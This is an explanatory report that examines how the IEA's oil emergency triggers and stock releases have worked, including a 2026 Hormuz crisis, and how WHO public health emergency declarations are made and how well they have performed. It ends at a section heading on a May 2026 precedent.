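CERM had covered disruptions of any size from the start. Under the 1995 decision, even after a loss of 7 per cent, the Board would normally try stock releases and demand cuts before sharing oil. The Secretariat was also to take full account of those measures when it reported whether a loss had reached the threshold. On a natural reading, a stock release could therefore bring a loss back below the threshold. For example, if members use 40 million barrels a day and lose 3.2 million, the loss is 8 per cent, but a release of 500,000 barrels a day would reduce it to 6.75 per cent.

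The IEA explained that the decision left the treaty unchanged and only stated a policy on how members would use their discretion. This is legally correct, but in practice members had put a political decision ahead of a mechanism designed mainly to avoid waiting for one. In its own history, the agency concedes that CERM lacks the "fail-safe" feature of the sharing system, but argues that the older system remains available for the worst cases.

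### The five releases

Members have used this approach in every collective action, the IEA's term for a coordinated release of emergency stocks. There were five by the end of 2022.

| Announced | Cause | Oil offered |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | War to drive Iraq out of Kuwait | 2.5 million barrels a day, a fifth of it from demand cuts and other measures |
| September 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels over 30 days |
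| June 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels over 30 days |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels |
| April 2022 | The same | 120 million barrels over six months |

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, and the UN embargo that followed, took 4.3 million barrels a day off the market. About two-thirds of the loss, roughly 2.9 million barrels a day, fell directly on IEA members. That was about 7 per cent of the 40 million they had used each day in 1979. Other producers, including Saudi Arabia and Venezuela, pumped more, so the Board found that supplies were sufficient and did not activate oil sharing, although spot prices doubled in two months.

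On 11 January 1991, four days before the UN deadline for Iraq to withdraw, the Board adopted a plan that gave nearly every country a figure in barrels per day. It left activation to Executive Director Helga Steeg, who gave notice on 17 January, the day the air campaign began. The plan was in effect a new trigger that specified a likely event and an official to make the finding, and gave governments 15 days to deliver without another vote. It was probably easier to agree on than the 1974 trigger because it covered one war, expected within days.

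Buyers took only about half of the oil that the United States and Germany offered, and the Energy Department puts the American drawdown at 17 million barrels. An IEA official, Peter Huggins, argued that the offer mattered more than the deliveries because it reassured traders. The agency's own review credited the allies' rapid military success with the decisive effect on the market, so the plan's contribution is hard to isolate. Antitrust law was again an obstacle. The IEA could not ask American companies for their views on the plan because their legal defence covered oil sharing but not stock releases. Congress did not extend the defence to stock releases until 1998.

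Hurricane Katrina shut down about 1.4 million barrels a day of American output in 2005, or 6 to 7 per cent of the country's consumption. A major natural disaster also counts under Lantzke's letter, so a slightly larger loss could have raised the question of whether the selective trigger applied. Members instead agreed within days to release emergency stocks, and European countries sent petrol that damaged American refineries could not produce.

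In 2011 IEA members waited four months after Libyan exports collapsed before announcing a stock release. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, fell about 6 per cent on the day of the announcement and recovered within weeks. In 2022 the first release did not stop Brent from climbing well above $100 a barrel. The IEA then warned that Russian output might fall by 3 million barrels a day from April, about 3 per cent of world consumption. Members agreed on a second release a day after the United States announced a much larger one of its own. Russian output fell by about 1 million barrels a day and then partly recovered.

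### Which explanation fits

The simplest explanation is that the trigger measured lost supply, while the harm came from higher prices. As a rough calculation, suppose that a 1 per cent rise in price cuts oil consumption by 0.05 per cent in the short run, which is within the range economists commonly use. A 4 per cent loss of supply then more than doubles the price, and a 7 per cent loss multiplies it by about four, so a trigger set at 7 per cent would operate only after a price shock on the scale of 1973–74. The calculation leaves out panic buying, which made 1979 worse. It also does not explain 1990, when prices doubled and members still released nothing until the war began. The Board afterwards reaffirmed that an actual or imminent physical loss of supply should remain its criterion.

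A second possibility is that the Secretariat avoided a finding that governments would have contested. The evidence for this is weak for the group trigger, since GAO, a severe critic, also described 1979 as a shortage of less than 7 per cent. The evidence is much stronger for the selective trigger, although in that case it was mostly the members who avoided the finding. They declined Sweden's request, approved a narrower reading a year later and then designed their 1980 measures to prevent another claim. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1982), two member states had temporary shortfalls above 7 per cent between 1978 and 1980, and both managed without the allocation scheme.

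They could manage because the market was moving oil to them. Producers sold 75 per cent of internationally traded crude to the major companies on long-term contracts in 1973, but only 42 per cent in 1979. Spot trading grew about twentyfold in the agency's first two decades. An embargo on a single country does less damage when that country can find other sellers and pay them. Turkey, which was short of money as well as oil in 1980, had to seek help through the IEA until a pipeline reopened in January 1981.

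George Horwich and David Weimer, who edited *Responding to International Oil Crises* (1988), took the market's success as a reason to abandon compulsory sharing. They argued that prices would distribute scarce oil better than the treaty formula and that governments should coordinate stock releases instead. The political scientist Robert Keohane had judged the IEA more favorably in *After Hegemony* (1984), which argues that governments use international institutions mainly to learn what others are doing and to make bargains easier to reach. On his account, the IEA failed in 1979, when its members competed for oil, and did better in 1980, when it encouraged them to use their stocks. It did not apply its formal sharing rules in either year.

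Keohane's reading also fits the later releases, since members relied on the data, reserves and habit of meeting that the 1974 agreement had created. His comparison of 1979 with 1980 is less convincing, because companies entered the 1980 crisis with full tanks and falling sales. In every case up to 2022, spare production elsewhere or oil in storage also covered most of the loss. The record is therefore weak evidence of whether governments would share oil when they were short themselves.

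## What did IEA members do when the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026?

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, almost stopped. In 2025, ships carried about 20 million barrels a day of crude oil and refined products through the strait, roughly a fifth of world consumption. Gulf producers ran short of storage and within two weeks had cut output by at least 10 million barrels a day, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* of 12 March 2026. Brent crude, which had cost about $72 a barrel before the war, reached $119.50 on 9 March.

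The IEA's Executive Director, Fatih Birol, called an extraordinary meeting of member governments on 10 March. The next day the IEA (2026) announced its sixth collective action. All 32 members had agreed to put 400 million barrels of emergency oil on the market, more than twice the total of the two 2022 releases.

Japan had said hours earlier that it would not wait for formal IEA approval and would start releasing oil as early as 16 March. According to an EU diplomat quoted in IENE's *IEA Tackles Iran War Oil Price Spikes with Record Stocks Release Plan* (2026), a republished Reuters story, the pressure for a release came mainly from the US government. The US Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, welcomed the plan but denied that the world was short of energy, saying the problem was with transit and was temporary.

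Each government chose its own amount, its own mix of oil and its own timetable. The pledges came to 426 million barrels when the IEA (2026) published them later in March:

| Country | Pledge (million barrels) | Share of total | Source of the oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | 40% | Government stocks |
| Japan | 79.8 | 19% | Government and industry stocks |
| Canada | 23.6 | 6% | Extra production |
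| South Korea | 22.5 | 5% | Not yet specified |
| Germany | 19.5 | 5% | Government stocks |
| France | 14.6 | 3% | Not yet specified |
| United Kingdom | 14.0 | 3% | Industry stocks |
| 23 others | 80.0 | 19% | Mostly stocks |

The list has no figure for Slovakia or Switzerland. Canada and Mexico promised to pump more oil instead of drawing on stocks, so about 28 million barrels of the "stock release" were new production.

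### Did members lose 7 per cent of their supply?

The treaty trigger depends on how much oil supply members lose, and most of the oil that left the Gulf went to countries outside the IEA. China took 37 per cent of the crude and India 14 per cent. A world shortage could therefore be very large while the members' own shortage stayed below the threshold.

The nearest published figures for the members cover the OECD, which includes every IEA country and a few smaller consumers such as Chile. OECD countries used 45.88 million barrels a day in 2025, so the 7 per cent threshold is about 3.2 million and the 12 per cent threshold about 5.5 million. The March report gives enough detail on trade for a rough estimate of the loss:

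- Japan and South Korea each received about 1.7 million barrels a day of crude through the strait.
- Of the 15 million barrels a day of crude that passed through it, Europe took 4 per cent (0.6 million) and the United States 3 per cent (0.45 million).
- Japan and South Korea also received 0.6 million barrels a day of naphtha, a raw material for plastics.

Together that is 5.05 million barrels a day, or 11 per cent of consumption. Europe also bought most of the Gulf's 0.38 million barrels a day of jet fuel exports, which would bring the total close to 12 per cent.

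Some of this oil could leave by another route. Saudi Arabia can pipe crude to the Red Sea, and its exports from there later rose by about 3 million barrels a day. The United Arab Emirates could send about 0.6 million more to a port outside the strait. Together, these amount to 24 per cent of the crude that used to pass through Hormuz. If members received their usual share of this rerouted oil, their loss would fall to about 4 million barrels a day.

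The Secretariat's fallback method, which applies the world's percentage loss to members, gives a lower figure. On 12 March the IEA expected world supply to fall that month by 8 million barrels a day, or 7.5 per cent, from 106.9 million in February.

| Estimate | Members' loss (million barrels a day) | Share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| All oil that members received through the strait | 5.05 | 11.0% |
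| The same, less crude sent by other routes | 4.0 | 8.7% |
| Same proportion as the world's loss in March | 3.4 | 7.5% |
| Treaty threshold | 3.2 | 7.0% |

All three estimates pass the threshold, though the third barely does. If the IEA had expected world supply to fall by 7.4 million barrels a day instead of 8 million, the third estimate would have been 6.9 per cent.

These figures probably overstate the loss that members eventually suffered, because they leave out oil that members could buy elsewhere. Before the war, the agency had forecast that world supply would exceed demand by 3.7 million barrels a day in 2026. Between February and May, China cut its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day, which left more for other buyers. But the treaty also covers losses that "can reasonably be expected", and the March report warned that losses would grow unless shipping quickly resumed. A finding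 in the second week of March that the 7 per cent threshold had been met would have been defensible. War was also one of the causes that Lantzke's 1980 letter accepted.

The case for the selective trigger was even stronger. Japan consumed about 3.1 million barrels a day in 2025 and received crude equal to more than half of that through Hormuz. Rerouting could not have reduced its direct loss to anywhere near the 7 per cent threshold.

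### Why members did not use the treaty

The announcement of 11 March does not mention the treaty trigger. Neither the plans that followed nor the IEA's own review of the crisis, *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026), mentions a finding under Article 19 or a member's request for one. There could still have been a private request or an unpublished calculation. These documents also do not explain why members chose a stock release over oil sharing, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

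Members were most likely following their 1995 policy of trying stock releases before oil sharing. In May the release supplied 2.5 million barrels a day. If the Secretariat deducted that from the 4 million estimated above, as the 1995 policy seems to allow, the remaining loss would be about 3 per cent, well below the trigger.

Members were also unanimous, so they did not need the reverse vote to overcome objections.

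Oil sharing would have required far more of the United States. It produced about 21.2 million barrels a day in 2025 and consumed 20.6 million, so it would have had no reserve obligation, and after a 7 per cent cut in demand its supply right would have been about 19.2 million. It would have owed other members the difference between production and that right, up to 2 million barrels a day, less any exports to non-members that it chose to maintain. At that rate it would have handed over more than its whole March pledge in three months, and American drivers would have had to use less fuel as well. Washington could not have blocked the measures alone, but it denied there was a shortage and would hardly have welcomed a finding of one.

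It is harder to explain why Japan did not ask for help. Its pledge equaled about 47 days of the crude it used to receive through the strait, and it held more in reserve. Japan would have been a claimant under the treaty, but it was the second-largest contributor to the collective action. Perhaps it was willing to contribute so much because it was releasing much of the oil close to its own refineries.

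### Eleven days against the treaty's clock

The decision came eleven days after the first strikes. Under the treaty, members have up to 23 days after a finding by the Secretariat to start cutting demand and sharing oil. If the Secretariat had made a finding on 10 March, they would have had to start by 2 April.

Collective action was not much faster than that. The IEA (2026) reported on 15 March that members in Asia and Oceania planned to release oil immediately, but those in Europe and the Americas would start only at the end of the month. Members could also have acted just as quickly under the treaty, because Article 22 would have let them bypass its timetable by unanimous agreement, which they reached on 11 March.

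The two procedures differ more in what happens afterwards. The treaty sets a deadline and a formula for each government's obligations, while the March decision let each act over a period "appropriate to the national circumstances". Several were still delivering their share in November.

### What the release did for supply and prices

According to Oil & Gas Journal, government stocks supplied 2.5 million barrels a day in May, 1.5 million in June and 0.75 million in July, and members had released 300 million barrels by the end of July. The pace slowed partly because crude had become easier to find in parts of Asia. The United States and Iran had agreed in June to reopen the strait, but fighting later resumed. From the end of July to 3 October, members released only another 25 million barrels, or about 0.4 million a day. On 8 October, North Sea crude reached $136 a barrel.

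Even at its fastest, 2.5 million barrels a day in May, the release replaced only about a seventh of the lost flow. An average of 2.7 million barrels a day passed through the strait from March to May, about 17 million fewer than before the war. Saudi pipeline exports, commercial stocks, higher American exports and China's import cuts made up for much of the rest. Shafaq News (2026), citing the IEA's annual outlook, reported that the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of supply by November. That was eight times the amount members had released.

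The effect on prices is harder to judge. Birol claimed on 16 March that the release had calmed markets, citing the sharp fall in oil prices over the previous week. Most of that fall came before the announcement. Brent dropped from its peak of $119.50 on 9 March to about $92, then rose nearly 4 per cent on the day of the decision and stood above $102 when Birol spoke, as ARY News' *IEA could release more oil stocks if needed, agency chief says* (2026) reported. Traders may have been expecting the release, and one trader, Gary Ross of Black Gold Investors, said prices already reflected it. In early April North Sea crude reached a record $144.

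Prices might have risen further without a release, so a continued rise does not prove that the release failed. The 2.5 million barrels a day released in May was about 2.4 per cent of world consumption. On the assumption used earlier for 1979, that a 1 per cent rise in price cuts consumption by 0.05 per cent, losing that oil would have raised the price by about 60 per cent. That estimate is almost certainly too high. Private owners would have sold more of their stocks as prices rose, and some probably held oil back because governments were selling.

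Assessing its own work in its November outlook, the IEA reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. TASS's *Global oil demand to fall by 2.7 mln bpd in 2026* (2026) reports the agency's view that prices had risen less than the scale of the disruption would suggest, and that the stock release was one of several reasons. Consumption figures also suggest that members were well protected. In May the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) forecast that OECD demand in the second quarter would be 0.93 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, a fall of about 2 per cent. Compulsory sharing would have required a cut of at least 7 per cent.

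### The October pledges

By the autumn, diesel was the main problem. Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries had added to the losses from the Gulf. President Trump, with midterm elections a month away, threatened to ban American diesel exports unless European governments released more of their own diesel. On 2 October the G7 agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel over four months.

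The G7 did not make clear whether its 100 million barrels were new oil. The Straits Times' *325 million barrels of oil from strategic reserves released* noted that 75 million barrels of the original 400 million were still outstanding. On 7 October the IEA put the undelivered amount at about 100 million, which matches the 426 million barrels that governments had actually pledged minus the 325 million they had released. Geo News (2026) reported that JPMorgan analysts concluded the headline figure was not 100 million barrels of new intervention, and that Germany's economy ministry spoke only of releasing volumes already settled in March. Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten* reported that EU countries also regarded the G7 agreement as completing their March commitments.

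The Governing Board met on 15 October and agreed to speed up the remaining deliveries, including more than 20 million barrels of diesel. About 330 million barrels had reached the market by then. Some members had already exceeded their pledges, while Spain had released 3.7 million of its 11.5 million barrels, according to The Business Times' *IEA to speed up release of oil stocks* (2026). The Board could not penalize slow members. They seem to have responded instead to a threat from Washington about exports, which the IEA does not control.

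The November figures largely support the critics. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), citing the agency's monthly review, reported that members had released 349 million barrels and planned to release another 71 million by the end of February 2027. The IEA compared the total of 420 million with the 400 million announced in March, but it is slightly less than the 426 million in the national pledges. The October decisions therefore changed the timing and emphasized diesel more, but added no oil to the total. Even the faster schedule was due to end almost a month after the G7's four-month period.

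Crude had fallen to about $93 a barrel by mid-November, which Fakti's *There Will Be a Surplus of Oil on the Global Market* (2026) attributes mainly to recovering Gulf exports. But European diesel still cost 77 per cent more than before the war. The release had also left governments with less oil for another emergency. The US strategic reserve fell from about 415 million barrels when the war began to 270.5 million on 27 November, its lowest level since 1982, according to UA.News' *US oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1982*.

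## How does the WHO declare an international health emergency?

Governments have given the WHO's Director-General the power to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and no government can veto the declaration. This power comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind 197 parties. By contrast, the IEA's member governments decided for themselves whether to act in March 2026.

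### Why SARS changed the rules

The 1969 version of the Regulations covered only six diseases, and by 1981 the list had shrunk to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a note from the WHO's regional office for the Americas. In 1995 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, asked for a broader text because travel was growing and new diseases kept emerging.

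That revision was still unfinished when SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, spread from southern China. The first cases appeared in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. The Regulations had not required a report because SARS was not on the list. About 8,000 people fell ill and nearly 800 died.

The Assembly adopted new Regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. They cover any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever its origin. The WHO may also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other governments. If it asks a state about such a report, the state must reply within 24 hours. The PHEIC gave the WHO a legal basis for the kind of alert it had improvised in 2003.

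WHO regulations bind every member that does not opt out by a deadline, whereas an ordinary treaty binds only governments that ratify it.

### From the hospital to the Director-General

Suppose a hospital admits 20 people with a severe pneumonia that no laboratory can identify. The Regulations expect every country to be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, using a flow chart in Annex 2. Governments must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from the wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events, officials answer four questions, as Hemmat et al. (2025) set out in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*:

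1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a substantial risk of international spread?
4. Is there a substantial risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The unidentified pneumonia meets this threshold on the first two questions alone. Since the 2024 amendments, Annex 2 has specifically told officials to apply the questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, which describes the first known cases of COVID-19.

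This threshold is deliberately low. A government could have to report an event that harms few people if it is unusual and likely to make other countries block trade. Reporting should do the country little harm at this stage, because the WHO generally must not release the information widely until the Director-General declares a PHEIC or another stated condition is met, such as confirmed international spread.

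The 24-hour deadline runs from the state's own assessment, so a government that delays the assessment can report weeks late and still claim to have met the deadline. The 48-hour standard describes a capacity that countries must build, and the Regulations set no penalty for missing it. The WHO's main remedy is its right to use reports from other sources. Under the 2024 amendments, if a state refuses the WHO's help and the risk is large enough, the organisation "should" tell other countries what it knows. The previous wording was "may", as the marked-up text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows.

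Under Article 12, a Director-General who believes that a PHEIC is occurring consults the affected state. If they agree that it is, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts which recommendations to issue. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC. The state may present its case to the committee but may not ask it to postpone the meeting.

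The Director-General chooses the committee's members from a roster of experts, and at least one should be nominated by the affected state. Their advice is not binding, and in 2022 the Director-General declared mpox an emergency although the committee was divided. The Regulations do not let member states vote to reverse the declaration, whereas IEA governments have several days to stop oil sharing after the Secretariat's finding. Governments could probably accept this because the declaration obliges them to do little.

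### The three-part definition

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. All three conditions must be met, but none has a numerical threshold. The Regulations do not define "extraordinary", and the third condition requires only a potential need for a coordinated response.

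The Director-General must also consider the Annex 2 questions, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence and the risk to travel and trade. Two reasonable people with the same facts could therefore reach different answers. Hemmat et al. studied explanations, not outbreaks, so their study would be the wrong way to settle which answer is right.

Hemmat et al. read 101 committee statements from April 2009 to November 2023 and found that the committees had applied the criteria inconsistently. Most statements before and during the COVID-19 emergency did not explain how the event met each part of the definition, though later ones gave more detail. During one Ebola outbreak, a committee found that the event was extraordinary and risked spreading internationally, but advised against a declaration because formal recommendations would not improve the response. The committee was judging whether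 a declaration would be useful, which is not part of the definition.

### What a declaration changes

Once the Director-General declares a PHEIC, he must issue temporary recommendations. These can include airport screening, proof of vaccination, quarantine or refusal of entry, and they can also advise countries to take no special measures. They expire after three months, but he can extend them for up to three months at a time.

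The Regulations also bar temporary recommendations from continuing beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. Polio became a PHEIC in May 2014, so its limit would have fallen in 2015, but the polio committee held its 45th meeting in May 2026, according to the WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The WHO has presumably treated each review as a new determination, which leaves the limit with almost no effect.

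The declaration has no expiry date. It ends when the Director-General decides, after consulting the affected states and the committee, that the event no longer meets the definition.

Legally, a declaration changes little for governments. The Regulations define temporary recommendations as non-binding advice. Governments may go further than the WHO advises, but they must give it their scientific reasons if their measures significantly disrupt international traffic. Most of the duties a declaration activates fall on the WHO, which must issue recommendations, coordinate the response and help countries obtain medical products.

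The practical effects are larger but less certain:

- **Money.** A declaration releases no fixed sum, though it helps agencies to appeal to donors. The Pandemic Fund, which the WHO and the World Bank set up, had granted more than $1.2 billion by February 2026, according to the WHO's *Six years after COVID-19’s global alarm* (2026). Those grants pay mainly for laboratories, surveillance and training before an emergency.
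- **Products.** Under its emergency listing procedure, the WHO reviews unlicensed vaccines, tests and medicines so that UN agencies and countries with weaker regulators can buy them. The procedure is meant mainly for a PHEIC, but the Director-General can open it earlier, as he did for mpox vaccines in August 2024, a week before declaring an emergency.
- **National measures.** Some domestic rules refer to the WHO's decision. US federal quarantine regulations, for example, include a PHEIC in their definition of a public health emergency. Governments can also respond with border closures that the WHO has advised against.

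### The higher alert

The amendments that the Assembly adopted on 1 June 2024 took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. They created a second level of alert, the pandemic emergency. It is a PHEIC whose cause is a communicable disease and which meets four further conditions:

1. It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
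3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving the whole of government and society.

Whenever the Director-General declares a PHEIC, he must also consider whether to declare a pandemic emergency, the higher level. The words "high risk" allow him to do so before hospitals are full. But all four conditions must hold, and the fourth concerns what governments ought to do, so judging it is as much a political matter as a medical one.

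The amended Regulations contain little to make the new alert trigger more effective international collaboration, although Health Policy Watch's *The world has won* reported that it would. Temporary recommendations are still non-binding at the higher level, and the WHO's new duty to remove barriers to medical products already applies in an ordinary PHEIC. Governments promise to support that work only "subject to applicable law and available resources". *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a paper from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, similarly concludes that the WHO has limited authority to act on access to products.

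Eleven states had rejected the amendments by November 2025: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed more time for domestic approval and expected to withdraw their rejections later. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political objections, mostly about sovereignty. An earlier amendment had cut the time for opting out from 18 months to 10, and some states probably rejected the amendments because this left their parliaments too little time.

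Five of the eleven belong to the European Union, although the Council of the European Union (2025) had invited all its members to accept the amendments without reservations. In the states that rejected them, a PHEIC still has legal status but a pandemic emergency does not.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

A duty to supply medical products would come from a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025. It relies on the Director-General's declarations under the Regulations. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease. They would donate at least 10 per cent of their output and sell the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices.

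Manufacturers would owe these products under contracts with the WHO, in a system that also gives them access to pathogen samples and genetic sequences. Governments have not finished the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which is meant to set the rules for that exchange. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains that countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

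Negotiators on pathogen access and benefit sharing missed their target of the May 2026 Assembly and reached no consensus in July. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports a dispute over whether users may obtain genetic sequences anonymously, as developed countries want. If users can do so, the WHO may not know which companies owe vaccines in return.

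The definition of a pandemic emergency also matters to these talks. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes a draft covering pathogens that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency. This definition would therefore help determine which samples countries must share, years before anyone declares such an emergency. After the November session, governments restated their aim to finish the annex for the May 2027 Assembly, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

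Until the agreement takes effect, declaring a pandemic emergency does not trigger a general duty to supply products. Influenza is a partial exception because the WHO has signed 19 contracts with manufacturers under an older framework, securing more than 900 million vaccine doses for future influenza pandemics.

### One alert or several

The most common criticism of the PHEIC's design is that it is either on or off. In 2016, an expert review after the West African Ebola epidemic proposed an intermediate alert. In January 2020, the Emergency Committee on the new coronavirus, divided over whether to advise a declaration, also asked the WHO to consider one.

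The cost formula for false alarms and misses supports having more than one alert level. Suppose that stocking hospitals with protective equipment costs 1 unit and avoids a loss of 20 if the emergency is real, for a net benefit of 19. Stocking is then worthwhile once the probability of an emergency reaches 5 per cent. Suppose that closing borders costs 10 units and brings a net benefit of 10, so it is worthwhile only at 50 per cent. A single alert at 20 per cent would come too late for the hospitals and too early for the borders. Two alerts, each with its own advice, would suit both decisions better.

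A lower level might also prevent governments from reading "not a PHEIC" as "no need to act". But the WHO already publishes risk assessments that rate outbreaks from low to very high, and governments can prepare based on those. A new formal level would help only if it prompted action that the existing ratings do not.

More levels also create more decisions to dispute. An affected government could press for the lower alert, and a cautious Director-General could choose it to avoid a harder decision. Levels can also be based on the wrong measure. The WHO's former six-phase influenza scale rose as a virus spread, regardless of its severity, so a mild strain could reach the top phase.

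In the 2024 negotiations, governments rejected an "early action alert" for events short of a PHEIC and added a level above the PHEIC, the pandemic emergency. Algeria's health ministry welcomed the creation of an early-warning mechanism before a PHEIC, but the adopted text does not contain one. The new level does not help the hospitals in the example, which need a signal before a PHEIC. It may even make the PHEIC less effective, if governments come to treat the PHEIC as the lesser alert and wait for the higher one.

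## How well have WHO emergency declarations worked?

The WHO has declared nine public health emergencies of international concern (PHEICs) since the current Regulations took effect in 2007. Seven have ended. The polio emergency was still in force in May 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency status*, and an Ebola emergency that began that month continued through November.

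| Emergency | First alarm | Declared | Delay | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 (swine) influenza | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 days | 10 August 2010 |
| Polio | No single date | 5 May 2014 | – | Still in force |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days | 29 March 2016 |
| Zika and birth defects | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 94 days | 18 November 2016 |
| Ebola, Kivu (eastern Congo) | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days | 26 June 2020 |
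| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox, worldwide | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 days | 11 May 2023 |
| Mpox, Africa | 23 November 2023 | 14 August 2024 | 265 days | 5 September 2025 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 days | Still in force |

The delays depend on what counts as the first alarm. The table counts from the first report that the WHO received or published about the event it later declared an emergency. For Zika, that is Brazil's report of babies born with abnormally small heads, although Brazil had already found the virus in May 2015. For the second mpox emergency, it is a WHO notice about a more dangerous strain that was spreading sexually in Congo.

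The median delay is about 12 weeks. The three longest delays were all for outbreaks that began in Africa. This looks bad for the WHO, but Ebola and mpox also spread more slowly than influenza or a new coronavirus, so officials can wait longer.

None of the nine declarations was a clear false alarm. H1N1 comes closest, because the virus turned out milder than experts had feared, but it spread worldwide and killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, by a later estimate from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Committees also considered at least three events that no Director-General declared an emergency, including MERS, another coronavirus, which was the subject of ten meetings from 2013 to 2015 and never became a pandemic. A body that considered a missed emergency 20 times as harmful as a false alarm would have raised many false alarms by now, but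 the WHO has in practice waited until it was nearly sure.

### Ebola in 2014

Guinea reported Ebola to the WHO in March 2014, about three months after the first infection. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) called the epidemic unprecedented on 31 March and said on 21 June that it was out of control. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, did not convene an Emergency Committee until 6 August, by which time four countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths.

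The Associated Press later obtained internal documents that help explain the delay. A memo from June 2014 warned that the affected countries might see a declaration, or even a committee meeting, as a hostile act. Officials also worried about the countries' economies and the pilgrimage to Mecca. The Regulations list none of these concerns as a criterion. An assessment panel appointed by the WHO and led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, concluded in July 2015 that the delays were significant and unjustifiable.

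The WHO's response team estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling about every 24 days. At that rate, they would have roughly quadrupled in the 48 days between MSF's June warning and the declaration.

Large-scale help followed the declaration. The WHO published a $490 million plan at the end of August, and in September the United States announced that it would send some 3,000 troops and the UN created a special mission. But two American aid workers had fallen ill in July, and an infected air passenger had carried the virus to Lagos. Those events would have alarmed governments anyway, so the declaration's effect is hard to measure.

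### COVID-19 in January and February 2020

On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, convened a committee on 22 January, two days after Chinese officials confirmed that the virus was passing between people. The members split almost evenly, and those who wanted to wait pointed to the small number of cases abroad. They met again the next day but still could not agree, and Tedros did not declare an emergency.

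When the committee met again on 30 January, confirmed cases had risen from fewer than 600 to more than 7,700. This time it advised a declaration, and Tedros made one that day. Fewer than 100 of those cases were outside China, in 18 countries, so most governments still had time to prepare.

Few governments responded well to the COVID-19 declaration. The WHO's emergency committee had advised against restrictions on travel and trade, yet the United States announced a day after the declaration that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. By 27 February, 38 countries had told the WHO about measures that significantly disrupted international traffic. Governments were slower to prepare at home. Although South Korea approved a commercial test on 4 February, American officials sent out faulty kits and did not let other laboratories use their own tests until the end of the month.

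On 11 March, with about 118,000 cases in 114 countries, Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic. The word had no legal effect under the Regulations at the time, but many governments closed schools and businesses within two weeks. Italian hospitals were filling in the same weeks, and television pictures of them probably did more to prompt the closures than either the WHO's declaration of an emergency in January or its use of "pandemic" in March.

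### Mpox in 2022

Mpox, a viral disease that causes painful sores, had mostly occurred in central and west Africa until May 2022, when it began to spread in Europe among men who have sex with men. The Emergency Committee advised against a declaration in June, when countries had reported about 3,000 cases. By its second meeting on 21 July, 72 countries had reported more than 14,500 cases. The committee was still divided, with nine members against a declaration and six in favour, but Tedros declared an emergency two days later.

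The opponents argued that few patients became severely ill and that most infections were in one group, which a declaration might stigmatise. Supporters pointed to the speed of the spread and to a new pattern of transmission. The two sides largely agreed on the facts, but differed on what "extraordinary" means and on whether an alarm would do more good than harm, a question the definition does not address.

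New cases peaked in August and then fell steeply. Vaccination and changes in sexual behaviour contributed, but several countries had begun vaccinating before the declaration, and cases in parts of Europe were already levelling off. African countries, where mpox had circulated for decades, received almost no vaccine. The episode shows that a Director-General can overrule a committee, but it is weaker evidence that doing so helped.

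### The May 2026 precedent

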